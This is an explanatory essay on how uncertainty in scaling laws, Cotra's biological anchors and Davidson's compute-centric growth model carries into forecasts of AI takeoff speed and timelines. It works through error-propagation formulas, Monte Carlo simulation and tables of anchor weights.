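# How uncertainty in scaling laws, biological anchors and growth models carries into forecasts of AI takeoff

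## What compute-based takeoff forecasts are made of

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. Some forecasters estimate the length of this period from compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. They estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, how fast developers' supply of compute is growing, and how much AI will speed up its own development once it can do part of the work.

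Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined takeoff speed in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, so a takeoff speed of one year is fast and one of twenty years is slow.

In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts even though the plumber has to be in the room. Tasks count in proportion to their economic value in 2020, which Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* measures by the money people earn while doing them. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and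 could finish them within a year if they made this a priority.

Automating a task requires enough copies of an AI system to replace everyone who does the work. If an AI system can write emails as well as a person, but the world has only enough hardware to run one copy, then AI can perform the task but not automate it. Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This definition does not specify how many copies can be run.

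Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that automating 20% of human labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour.

### What takeoff speed leaves out

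The definition concerns what AI could do if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, which concerns AI's effects on the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a well-known test of impact takeoff, which counts it as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Either kind of takeoff could be faster than the other. Impact takeoff would be slower if regulation delayed the use of very capable systems for decades. It would be faster if weak systems faced long delays and strong ones short delays, because their effects would then arrive closer together. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important, but he forecasts capabilities takeoff because fewer things influence it.

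A forecast stated in terms of the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate is hard to score directly, even after the fact. Anyone can look up world output, but no statistical office publishes this share, and Davidson grants that there is no straightforward way to measure it today.

Takeoff speed is also separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Suppose AI could first automate every cognitive task in 2040. Takeoff would last one year if AI reached the 20% milestone in 2039, or ten years if it did so in 2030. Within this framework, though, a slower takeoff can bring AGI forward. If the compute needed for AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff means that useful but weaker systems arrive earlier and help build their successors.

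In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything. Davidson treats that period as a separate question because he thinks the bigger dispute is about the approach to AGI. Other forecasters start from a different point, such as when AI can do all of a company's coding. Two forecasts of a "three-year takeoff" may therefore cover different periods.

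### FLOP and effective compute

Training an AI model means showing it examples, or letting it attempt a task, and adjusting it a little each time so that it does better. Forecasters count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, often written 1e23. Training compute is a total, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a machine, or by analogy a brain, works.

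Because the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. Davidson estimates that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, or roughly 2.5 OOMs larger.

Raw FLOP would make a poor yardstick over time, since researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same performance from less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. With 2020 as the base year, if algorithms in 2025 need a tenth as many FLOP for the same result, then each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world at a given moment, this gives an identity:

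effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so their growth rates add. In a hypothetical year when algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys one and a half times as many FLOP, and the biggest spender triples its budget, effective compute grows ninefold, or just under one OOM. Davidson splits the spending factor into the world's total spending on AI compute and the fraction of that compute that goes to a single run. The fraction can rise very quickly while it is small, but it has a ceiling, and it stops adding to growth once a developer reaches that ceiling.

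Davidson makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an absurdly large one, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. Later progress in algorithms then only reduces the compute required. This rules out discoveries that make possible what no amount of training with 2020 algorithms could have achieved. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that also relies on effective compute, lists this simplification among its limitations, since treating algorithmic progress as a single dimension misses that an improvement may help more at one scale of training than at another.

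### The chain of calculation

The calculation starts with the training requirement, the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Since nobody has trained AGI, the number has to come from indirect evidence, and this is where biological anchors enter. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived it from brains, genomes and evolution. The family of estimates to which she gave most weight has this form:

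training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F by comparison with the computing speed of the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. K and α come from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to training results from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs for one data point, meaning enough to tell whether a change made it better or worse. The first step of the forecast therefore multiplies a guess about the brain by a value from a curve fitted to much smaller networks.

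A takeoff forecast also needs a compute requirement for the 20% milestone. Davidson gets it from the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed for AGI to that needed for 20% of tasks. His evidence for the size of the gap includes the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and how ability varies with brain size in humans and other animals. He says this evidence only weakly informs his guesses, which seems right.

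The next input is the growth of effective compute. Cotra mostly extended past trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending. Davidson instead used growth models for algorithms and chip prices. These are equations from economics that relate research effort to the rate of progress and allow for each gain taking more effort than the last. He fitted them to historical spending on hardware and software research, guessed how that spending would rise as investors recognized AI's potential, and calculated the resulting progress.

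The forecaster then has to estimate what share of tasks AI can perform at a given level of effective compute, and this step has the least data behind it of any in the forecast. Davidson borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI capacity as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the valleys and science on the peaks. Effective compute sets the water level. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that introduced the framework, Davidson explains that he fixes the levels of effective compute needed for 20% and 100% of tasks and interpolates between them. Scaling laws give this step some support because they show regular returns to larger training runs, but they predict a model's error, and no fitted law converts error into a share of the economy's tasks.

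Forecasts use growth models a second time to represent how automating tasks feeds back into the growth of effective compute. When AI takes over half the tasks in a field of research, the people who did them can move to the other half, which doubles the human effort on each remaining task. If AI also does far more work on its half than people did, output rises further, up to a limit that depends on how severely the remaining human tasks constrain it. Economists represent that severity with a single number, the bottleneck parameter rho. Davidson applies the same reasoning to software research, hardware research and the economy at large. A larger economy then has more to spend on training runs.

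The model runs in a loop. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which tasks AI can now automate, and the resulting changes in algorithms, chips and budgets, which feed into the next step. It records the dates on which AI could automate 20% and 100% of tasks. The later date is a timeline, and the interval between the two measures takeoff speed. The simulation is needed only because of the feedback. At a steady half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a gap of 3 OOMs takes six years to cross. With feedback, the speed changes during the crossing, depending on how much of the gap has already been crossed.

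### Where the approach came from

Measuring AI against the brain's computing power goes back to Moravec, who was writing about it in 1976, and to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They asked when computers would match the brain's operations per second. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, instead used the brain to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she asked how much compute training would require and when someone could afford it. Her method gives a date for transformative AI but not a takeoff speed. Davidson kept her method for the training requirement and added partial automation and its feedback on research and investment. *GATE*, which Epoch AI built, arranges much the same chain into three modules, for AI development,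 automation and the wider economy. One of the main differences is that Davidson assumed a path for spending, while in *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses the spending that maximises the value of consumption over time. Some models from late 2025 and 2026 no longer use the brain and set the requirement by extrapolating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI completes at a stated success rate.

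### Three ways to be wrong

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of an input to a given model. One example is the horizon length H in Cotra's formula. She considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, which made H her biggest source of uncertainty. A forecaster can carry this uncertainty through a calculation by replacing the single value with a probability distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra for using single values for the halving time of compute prices and the efficiency of algorithms, which he said made her forecast overconfident. Scott Alexander quotes him approvingly in a 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

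Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations and inputs a model should have. Davidson's model includes compute and software but has no term for data or for the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. Karnofsky has a closely related worry about Cotra's method, which treats computing power as the bottleneck. He writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers might be able to pay for all the compute and still find it prohibitively hard to give an AI enough attempts at the task that matters. Takeoff could be slower than Davidson calculates if data is scarce, or faster if developers can produce it quickly. Capturing this uncertainty requires a different model, because widening the distributions on the existing inputs does not add data as an input.

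The training requirement and the effective FLOP gap are dependent, meaning that learning one should change what a forecaster believes about the other. Suppose AGI needs 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest training run to date. Today's systems cannot readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so the gap between that threshold and AGI must be smaller than 3 OOMs. A forecaster who draws the two numbers independently will sometimes pair that requirement with a gap of 6 OOMs, which implies that a training run a thousand times smaller than the largest to date would have been enough for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks.

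## How an error in an input becomes an error in a date

The simplest takeoff model divides a distance by a speed:

T = G / v

The length of takeoff in years is T = G / v, where G is the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and v is the number of OOMs by which the effective compute of the largest training run grows in an average year. Before turning to his simulation, Davidson used a gap of 4 OOMs and a speed of 0.5 OOMs a year to get 4 / 0.5 = 8 years, assuming that AI does nothing to speed up its own development. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster can use the same formula with G as the distance from today's largest training run to the training requirement, then add T to the current year.

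Because G counts factors of ten, a very large error in FLOP shifts the date by only a modest number of years. If an estimate of the training requirement is a hundred times too high, G is too large by 2, and at 0.5 OOMs a year the forecast puts AGI four years too late. An error in speed shifts the date more when the gap is larger. If the true speed is 0.4 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, a gap of 4 OOMs takes ten years instead of eight, and a gap of 8 takes twenty instead of sixteen.

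*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of Davidson's framework, applies the formula to three cases. The median case, with a gap of 3.5 OOMs and a speed of 1.3 OOMs a year, gives about three years. The aggressive case (1 OOM at 2 a year) gives half a year, and the conservative one (8 OOMs at 0.5 a year) gives sixteen years. The longest takeoff is 32 times the shortest, with the gap contributing a factor of 8 and the speed a factor of 4. The two extreme cases are a poor guide to how far off a typical forecast would be, because each combines a gap and a speed that both shorten takeoff or both lengthen it.

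### Combining independent errors

Suppose that the errors in G and v are independent. The usual measure of the size of an error is the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the typical distance between a quantity and its average. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a rule for combining such errors when a formula only multiplies and divides. For T = G / v it comes to

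(σ_T / T)² ≈ (σ_G / G)² + (σ_v / v)²

Each term is a relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the estimate. Suppose Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs has a standard deviation of 1.5, and his speed of 0.5 OOMs per year has a standard deviation of 0.15. Both standard deviations are illustrative and do not come from Davidson. The relative errors are 37.5% and 30%, their squares add to about 0.23, and the square root of that is 0.48. Dividing the gap by the speed gives a takeoff of about 8 years, and 48% of that is 3.8 years, so the estimate is about 8 years plus or minus 3.8.

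Alone, the error in the gap would produce an error of 3 years in the date, and the error in the speed would produce one of 2.4 years. Together they produce an error of 3.8 years, less than the sum of 5.4, because independent errors often offset each other. Because the rule squares the errors, the larger one has a disproportionate effect on the total. Halving the error in the speed would only reduce the total to 3.2 years, while halving the error in the gap would reduce it to 2.8. If wide gaps tend to go with slow growth, the errors offset each other less often and the rule understates the spread.

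The speed is itself a sum of growth rates, so the squares of their absolute errors add if the errors are independent. The slide presentation adds 0.3 OOMs a year from spending, 0.2 from cheaper compute and 0.8 from better algorithms to get 1.3. If each rate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be 0.17, or 13% of the speed, even though 0.1 is half of the estimate for cheaper compute.

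### Where the rule breaks down

The rule rests on what NIST calls a first-order Taylor series approximation, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the best estimate. This works if the inputs stay close to their estimates. In the example, the straight line shortens takeoff by 1.6 years for every extra 0.1 OOMs a year of speed. When v is 0.2, two standard deviations below its estimate, the line gives a takeoff of 12.8 years instead of the true 20. When v is 0.8, two standard deviations above, it gives 3.2 years instead of 5. A takeoff length three standard deviations below the 8-year estimate would be negative, which is impossible.

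The curve also raises the average time. Suppose the speed is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.65 OOMs a year, which keeps the mean at 0.5 and the standard deviation at 0.15. A gap of 4 OOMs then takes either 11.4 or 6.2 years, for a mean of 8.8, whereas dividing the gap by the average speed gives 8. The mean is longer because the slow case adds 3.4 years and the fast case saves only 1.8. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, and the effect grows as the distribution of speeds gets wider.

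Some distributions for v leave the takeoff time T without a finite mean. A bell curve does this because it puts a small probability on values around zero, where T goes to infinity. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008), a guide to uncertainty from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, notes that some quantities have no mean or standard deviation, but that one can always find an interval that contains the quantity with a given probability. Forecasters therefore have good reason to report medians and percentiles.

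Working in logarithms fixes much of this for the simple model. Since log T = log G − log v, the squared errors of the logarithms add exactly if the inputs are independent, however wide the errors are. This no longer works if the speed changes during the crossing, because T is then not a simple ratio of G to v.

### What a changing speed does to errors

Davidson's eight-year estimate includes a slowdown in growth. In his toy calculation, effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, while developers put a rising share of the world's AI chips into a single run. Growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year once that share reaches its ceiling. The rising share covers 1 OOM of the 4-OOM gap, and the other 3 take roughly eight years at the slower rate. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years, so halving the gap cuts the time by more than half. Errors in the gap matter more here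 than in the constant-speed formula because any extra OOM is added at the end, when growth is slowest.

When AI speeds up research, the extra OOM comes when progress is fastest. A simple way to represent this is to let the speed grow exponentially from a starting value v0, so that at time t it is v0 exp(at), where a is the acceleration rate. Adding up the distance covered by time T gives G = v0 (exp(aT) − 1) / a, and solving for T gives

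T = ln(1 + aG / v0) / a

Suppose the starting speed v0 is 0.5 OOMs a year and the acceleration rate a is 0.3, so the speed rises by about 35% a year. A gap of 4 OOMs then takes about 4.1 years to cross, and a gap of 8 OOMs takes about 5.9 years. Without feedback, the same gaps take 8 and 16 years. The table gives the takeoff time in years for several acceleration rates, all with the same starting speed.

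| Acceleration rate a | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.15 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

At an acceleration rate of 0.3, the speed reaches 1.7 OOMs a year by the end of a 4 OOM gap, and one more OOM would take about half a year instead of two years. With the same illustrative spreads as before, the error in the gap now shifts the date by about 0.9 years instead of 3, and the error in the starting speed shifts it by about 0.7 instead of 2.4. The acceleration rate is also uncertain, and if its standard deviation is 0.15, it contributes another 0.9 years. The combined error is then about 1.4 years, compared with the 1.1 a forecaster would report by treating the rate as known.

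How much acceleration shrinks errors in the gap depends on what drives the acceleration. In the formula above, each OOM that developers cross adds the same amount to the speed. A footnote in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives another toy model, in which the speed depends on the fraction of the gap that remains. With half of the gap left, progress is twice as fast as it would be without automation, and with a quarter left it is four times as fast. Takeoff covers the last 80% of the gap, since AI can already automate 20% of tasks when takeoff begins, and automation makes this stretch 2.5 times quicker. Davidson's full simulation gives a similar speedup for his best-guess inputs, with takeoff lasting about 12 years without automation and 5 with it.

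Under this second kind of feedback, though, a gap twice as wide still takes twice as long to cross, because AI has to advance twice as many OOMs before it automates the same share of research. A 40% error in the gap therefore remains a 40% error in the takeoff time. Davidson's simulation combines the two patterns. It ties automation to progress across the gap, but human investment in research also grows each year regardless of the gap's width. Errors in the gap should therefore shrink less in his model than the table suggests.

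### Monte Carlo simulation

Most forecasting models are too complicated for formulas like these, but Monte Carlo simulation works for nearly any model. OIML recommends it where a straight-line approximation is inadequate or where the output's distribution is markedly lopsided. The forecaster first writes down the model and gives each input a probability distribution, or a joint distribution to inputs that depend on each other. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input, runs the model and stores the result. For T = G / v, one draw might have a gap of 2.5 OOMs and a speed of 0.6 OOMs per year, which gives a takeoff of 4.2 years. The next might have a gap of 6.1 OOMs and a speed of 0.4 OOMs per year, which gives 15.3 years.

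After thousands of such runs, the computer sorts the results from shortest to longest. Davidson used 10,000 runs, so the 1,000th shortest takeoff marks the 10th percentile. If 700 of those runs give a takeoff of less than a year, the estimated probability of such a takeoff is 7%. This method handles curvature and lopsided inputs without approximating the equations. Running the model only once, on best guesses, can mislead because the result of using the median inputs may differ from the median result across all the runs.

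The forecaster's model and input distributions determine the output distribution, and the random draws only approximate it. The sampling error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so at 10,000 runs it is 1% of the output's standard deviation. Ten million runs would make the approximation more precise but add no information about AI. OIML treats the input distributions as degrees of belief based on the available information, and a 7% chance of a fast takeoff is also a degree of belief.

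For this reason, a simulation cannot reveal an error in its own equations. With the illustrative spreads for G and v, the results centre on about 8 years under T = G / v and about 4 years under the version with an acceleration rate of 0.3. Neither set of results shows that the other model might be right. Davidson "eye-ball adjusted" his simulation's results to allow for omissions he knew about. He put about 10% more probability on a takeoff of under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and made takeoff about 30% longer in general because of delays that the equations leave out.

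A simulation also omits the uncertainty in any input that the forecaster enters as a single number. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal found two such inputs in the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with its scenario *AI 2027*. One method in that model extrapolates the time horizon until AI can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes. In the runs with accelerating growth, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% probability, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before.

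The first of these omissions did much less damage than the second. At the model's central value of 4.5 months for the first doubling, sixteen doublings take about 37 months and carry the horizon from 15 minutes to about eight years of full-time work. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even an infinite number of them would take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would therefore delay the result by just eight months. titotal reports that when a Reddit user ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, partly because some runs have no built-in shortening, and the extra 36 doublings would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each.

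If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the same sixteen doublings would need about 50 months, and at 15% they would need about 28. Using a fixed 10% ignores this range, and titotal complains that the forecasters gave no reason for choosing that value. In a later version, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, allowed for uncertainty in the figure. The team also replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

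Using too narrow a range for an input has a similar but milder effect. Davidson sampled every input except the training requirement between a "conservative" and an "aggressive" value, so none of his 10,000 runs could use values outside those limits for these inputs. He acknowledges that this makes extreme results rarer.

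## Estimating AGI's training compute from brains and evolution

The training requirement has by far the widest range of any input to these forecasts. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said her estimate of it spans about 22 OOMs. At a steady 0.5 OOMs a year, developers would need 44 years to cross that range. The range is wide because she combined six biological anchors, whose medians run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. Five of the six start from the computing speed of the human brain.

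Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a single transformative model, not AGI as Davidson defines it. Anyone who uses her numbers for AGI assumes that the two need similar amounts of compute.

### How fast the brain computes

To estimate the brain's speed, Cotra drew on a colleague's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer.

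Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. Assuming 1 FLOP per signal at the low end and 50 at the high end gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible, and thinks the reasons to go lower are stronger than the reasons to go higher.

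The functional method starts with the computation AI uses to approximate the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because it is unclear what that part of the visual cortex is doing and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. The limit method calculates a maximum for the brain's computation from its energy supply, using Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He thinks the true requirement is probably below that maximum, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. He only briefly discusses the communication method, which infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

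Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. If his best guess is right, the Fugaku supercomputer, which could do about 4e17 FLOP per second in 2020, was already fast enough to run a brain-sized model, though training one would take far more compute.

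### From a brain-sized model to a training run

Cotra gave 65% of her weight to three neural network anchors, which assume that a transformative model would be about as large as the brain and would learn much as current networks do. They share the formula F × H × K × P^α and differ only in the horizon length H. The medium-horizon anchor, her favourite, works like this with central values:

1. The brain runs at about 1e15 FLOP per second. Cotra multiplies by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She allows about 3 OOMs of error on either side.
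2. In current networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model processes an input. Matching human speech and reaction times would take 0.1 to 10 such passes a second. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second, and she settles on a ratio of about 30, which makes P about 3e14 parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain.
3. Her scaling law, with K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, gives 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points.
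4. The median medium horizon is about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 subjective seconds, per data point.

Multiplying these gives the training requirement:

1e16 × 32,000 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3e34, about a seventh as much. She calculated it from full probability distributions, so it need not equal the product of the central values. A factor of seven is also small compared with the other uncertainties. At her optimistic 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1e35 FLOP would cost a million trillion dollars. Karnofsky gives the same ballpark figure for training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks.

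An error in the estimate of the brain's speed affects the training requirement twice. A faster brain implies a model that does more arithmetic per second and has more parameters, which require more data. With α at 0.8, the training requirement grows as the 1.8th power of the brain's speed. If the brain is 100 times faster than Cotra thought, the estimated requirement is 3.6 OOMs too low, and a forecast that assumes growth of 0.5 OOMs a year is about seven years too early.

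### How much experience makes one data point

The horizon length matters even more. Cotra divided the plausible values into three bands: short (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds), medium (1,000 to 1 million), and long (1 million to 1 billion, where 1 billion seconds is about 32 years). Within each band, she gave every order of magnitude the same probability.

Her case for long horizons rests on meta-learning, training a model to be good at learning new things. A transformative model would probably need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and current training methods need vastly more examples than people do. Natural selection seems to have produced efficient learners over many generations, each lasting months or years. Telling which of two slightly different models learns better may likewise take months or years of experience.

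There are also good reasons to think shorter horizons could be enough. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A long problem may also break down into short steps. In Karnofsky's example, a model trained to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

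If training mixes horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds in steps of ten. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. With q at 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With q at 0.2, it is 4.4 years, which raises the training compute requirement by more than 5 OOMs. She had no strong evidence for any particular q. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this part of her report the most contentious, and some thought she had overestimated how much compute the tasks would require.

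Cotra's H describes the experience behind one data point in training, not the length of the tasks that the finished model can do. The fact that AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours therefore doesn't rule out the anchor measured in seconds, contrary to Scott Alexander's argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* If a model learned mostly from short-horizon data and went on to complete hour-long tasks, that would support the short-horizon anchor, because one of Cotra's arguments for it was that short-horizon skills might carry over to longer tasks.

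### Lifetimes, genomes and evolution

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. That is only ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system. Cotra put the median 3 OOMs higher, at 1e27, partly because existing models need far more data than people. AlphaStar, for example, trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 human lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough sense of physics. Cotra gave the estimate a spread of about 5 OOMs, with a long tail towards higher values.

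For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized F and the scaling law but set the number of parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Her reasoning was that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than directly over brains. She used a horizon of 1 to 32 years, which gives a median of 3e33 FLOP. The distribution is narrower than those of the neural network anchors because the size of the genome is well known.

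She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of FLOP a second and nobody knew how to build or train anything like that. If it were possible, a mouse-sized version that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, yet no one had made one. She found the anchor more useful as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training data has to be long-horizon.

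The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years (about 1e16 seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does some 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP every second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. She added a spread of about 5 orders of magnitude here too, with the long tail towards lower values, since researchers could probably improve on natural selection. She considered lowering the median for the same reason but decided against it, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation in other ways.

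### Combining the anchors

The table lists the anchors from cheapest to most expensive, with Cotra's medians and weights.

| Anchor | What she multiplies | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain speed × 32 years, then raised by 3 OOMs | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model speed × data points × about 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Model speed × data points for 7.5e8 parameters × about 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |
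| Neural network, medium horizon | Model speed × data points × about 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Model speed × data points × about 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Ancestors' combined speed × 600 million years | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | | Above evolution | 10% |

The lifetime median is 1e28 FLOP instead of 1e27 because Cotra lowered the probability of very small requirements. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a run of that size or slightly larger could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close. She ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, left those above 1e27 unchanged, and gradually reduced the adjustment in between, so that a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime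 anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others. She also gave the lifetime anchor less weight because of its 30% loss.

The weights are her probabilities that each anchor best describes the minimum compute needed. To draw a value from the combined distribution, one picks an anchor with probability equal to its weight, then draws a requirement from that anchor alone. One draw in twenty therefore comes from the lifetime anchor and one in ten from the evolution anchor, however far apart their estimates are. Averaging the anchors' estimates instead would pull nearly every draw towards the middle.

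The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible here, but did not see how 50% could be. By her figures, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet the system could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Evolution was also inefficient, since its populations were larger than the search required and luck often decided which animals survived.

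She could not estimate how much more compute this case would need, so she assumed that it would rule out transformative AI for the rest of the century. That caps her probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 90%. Epoch AI's summary puts her actual figure at about 78%, so this case accounts for almost half of the 22% probability that transformative AI does not arrive by then.

### Disagreement between anchors and errors they share

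Leaving out the 10% reserve, Cotra's medians for the anchors have a weighted standard deviation of about 3.5 OOMs. That much uncertainty would remain even if she knew each anchor's answer exactly, because she would still not know which anchor to believe. If each anchor also has an internal standard deviation of 3 OOMs, an illustrative figure, the total is √(3.5² + 3²), or about 4.6 OOMs. Better neuroscience would reduce the spread within the anchors, but it would not settle whether training resembles a lifetime or all of evolution.

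In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, one forecaster centres the requirement on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. That spread is much narrower than Cotra's, and narrower even than the disagreement between her medians. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* calls Cotra's report the most useful one on the subject, but doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

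The six anchors are also only partly independent. Five of them, which carry 80% of the weight, use Cotra's estimate of the human brain's computing speed. If the brain is 100 times faster than Cotra assumed, the lifetime and genome medians rise by 2 orders of magnitude and the neural network medians by 3.6. The evolution anchor does not use this estimate, but it assumes that a nematode's 7,500 synapses perform about 10,000 FLOP per second, which is roughly the rate per synapse that Cotra uses for humans. An error in that rate would therefore shift all six anchors in the same direction. The genome anchor and the three neural network anchors also share a scaling law and the assumption that a model needs ten times the brain's compute.

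These shared errors do not change the shape of the mixture, because each draw uses only one anchor. They matter when a forecaster treats agreement between anchors as confirmation, or learns something new about the brain. A discovery that made the brain seem to perform more computation per second would raise the compute estimates across most of the distribution.

### What happens when an anchor goes

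Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that removing every anchor except the one with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. This is because that medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, with 35% of the total weight below it and 35% above it, counting the reserve.

A simplified version of the mixture gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose each anchor is a bell curve in OOMs, centred on Cotra's median, with a standard deviation of 3. The median of the whole mixture is then about 1e35 FLOP. If the weight of a removed anchor is shared out among the rest in proportion, the median moves as follows:

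| Change | Shift in the median (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| Remove lifetime | +0.3 |
| Remove evolution | −0.6 |
| Remove genome | +0.3 |
| Remove short horizon | +1.3 |
| Remove medium horizon | +0.6 |
| Remove long horizon | −0.8 |
| Keep only medium horizon, with no reserve | −0.5 |
| Raise the reserve from 10% to 25% | +1.4 |

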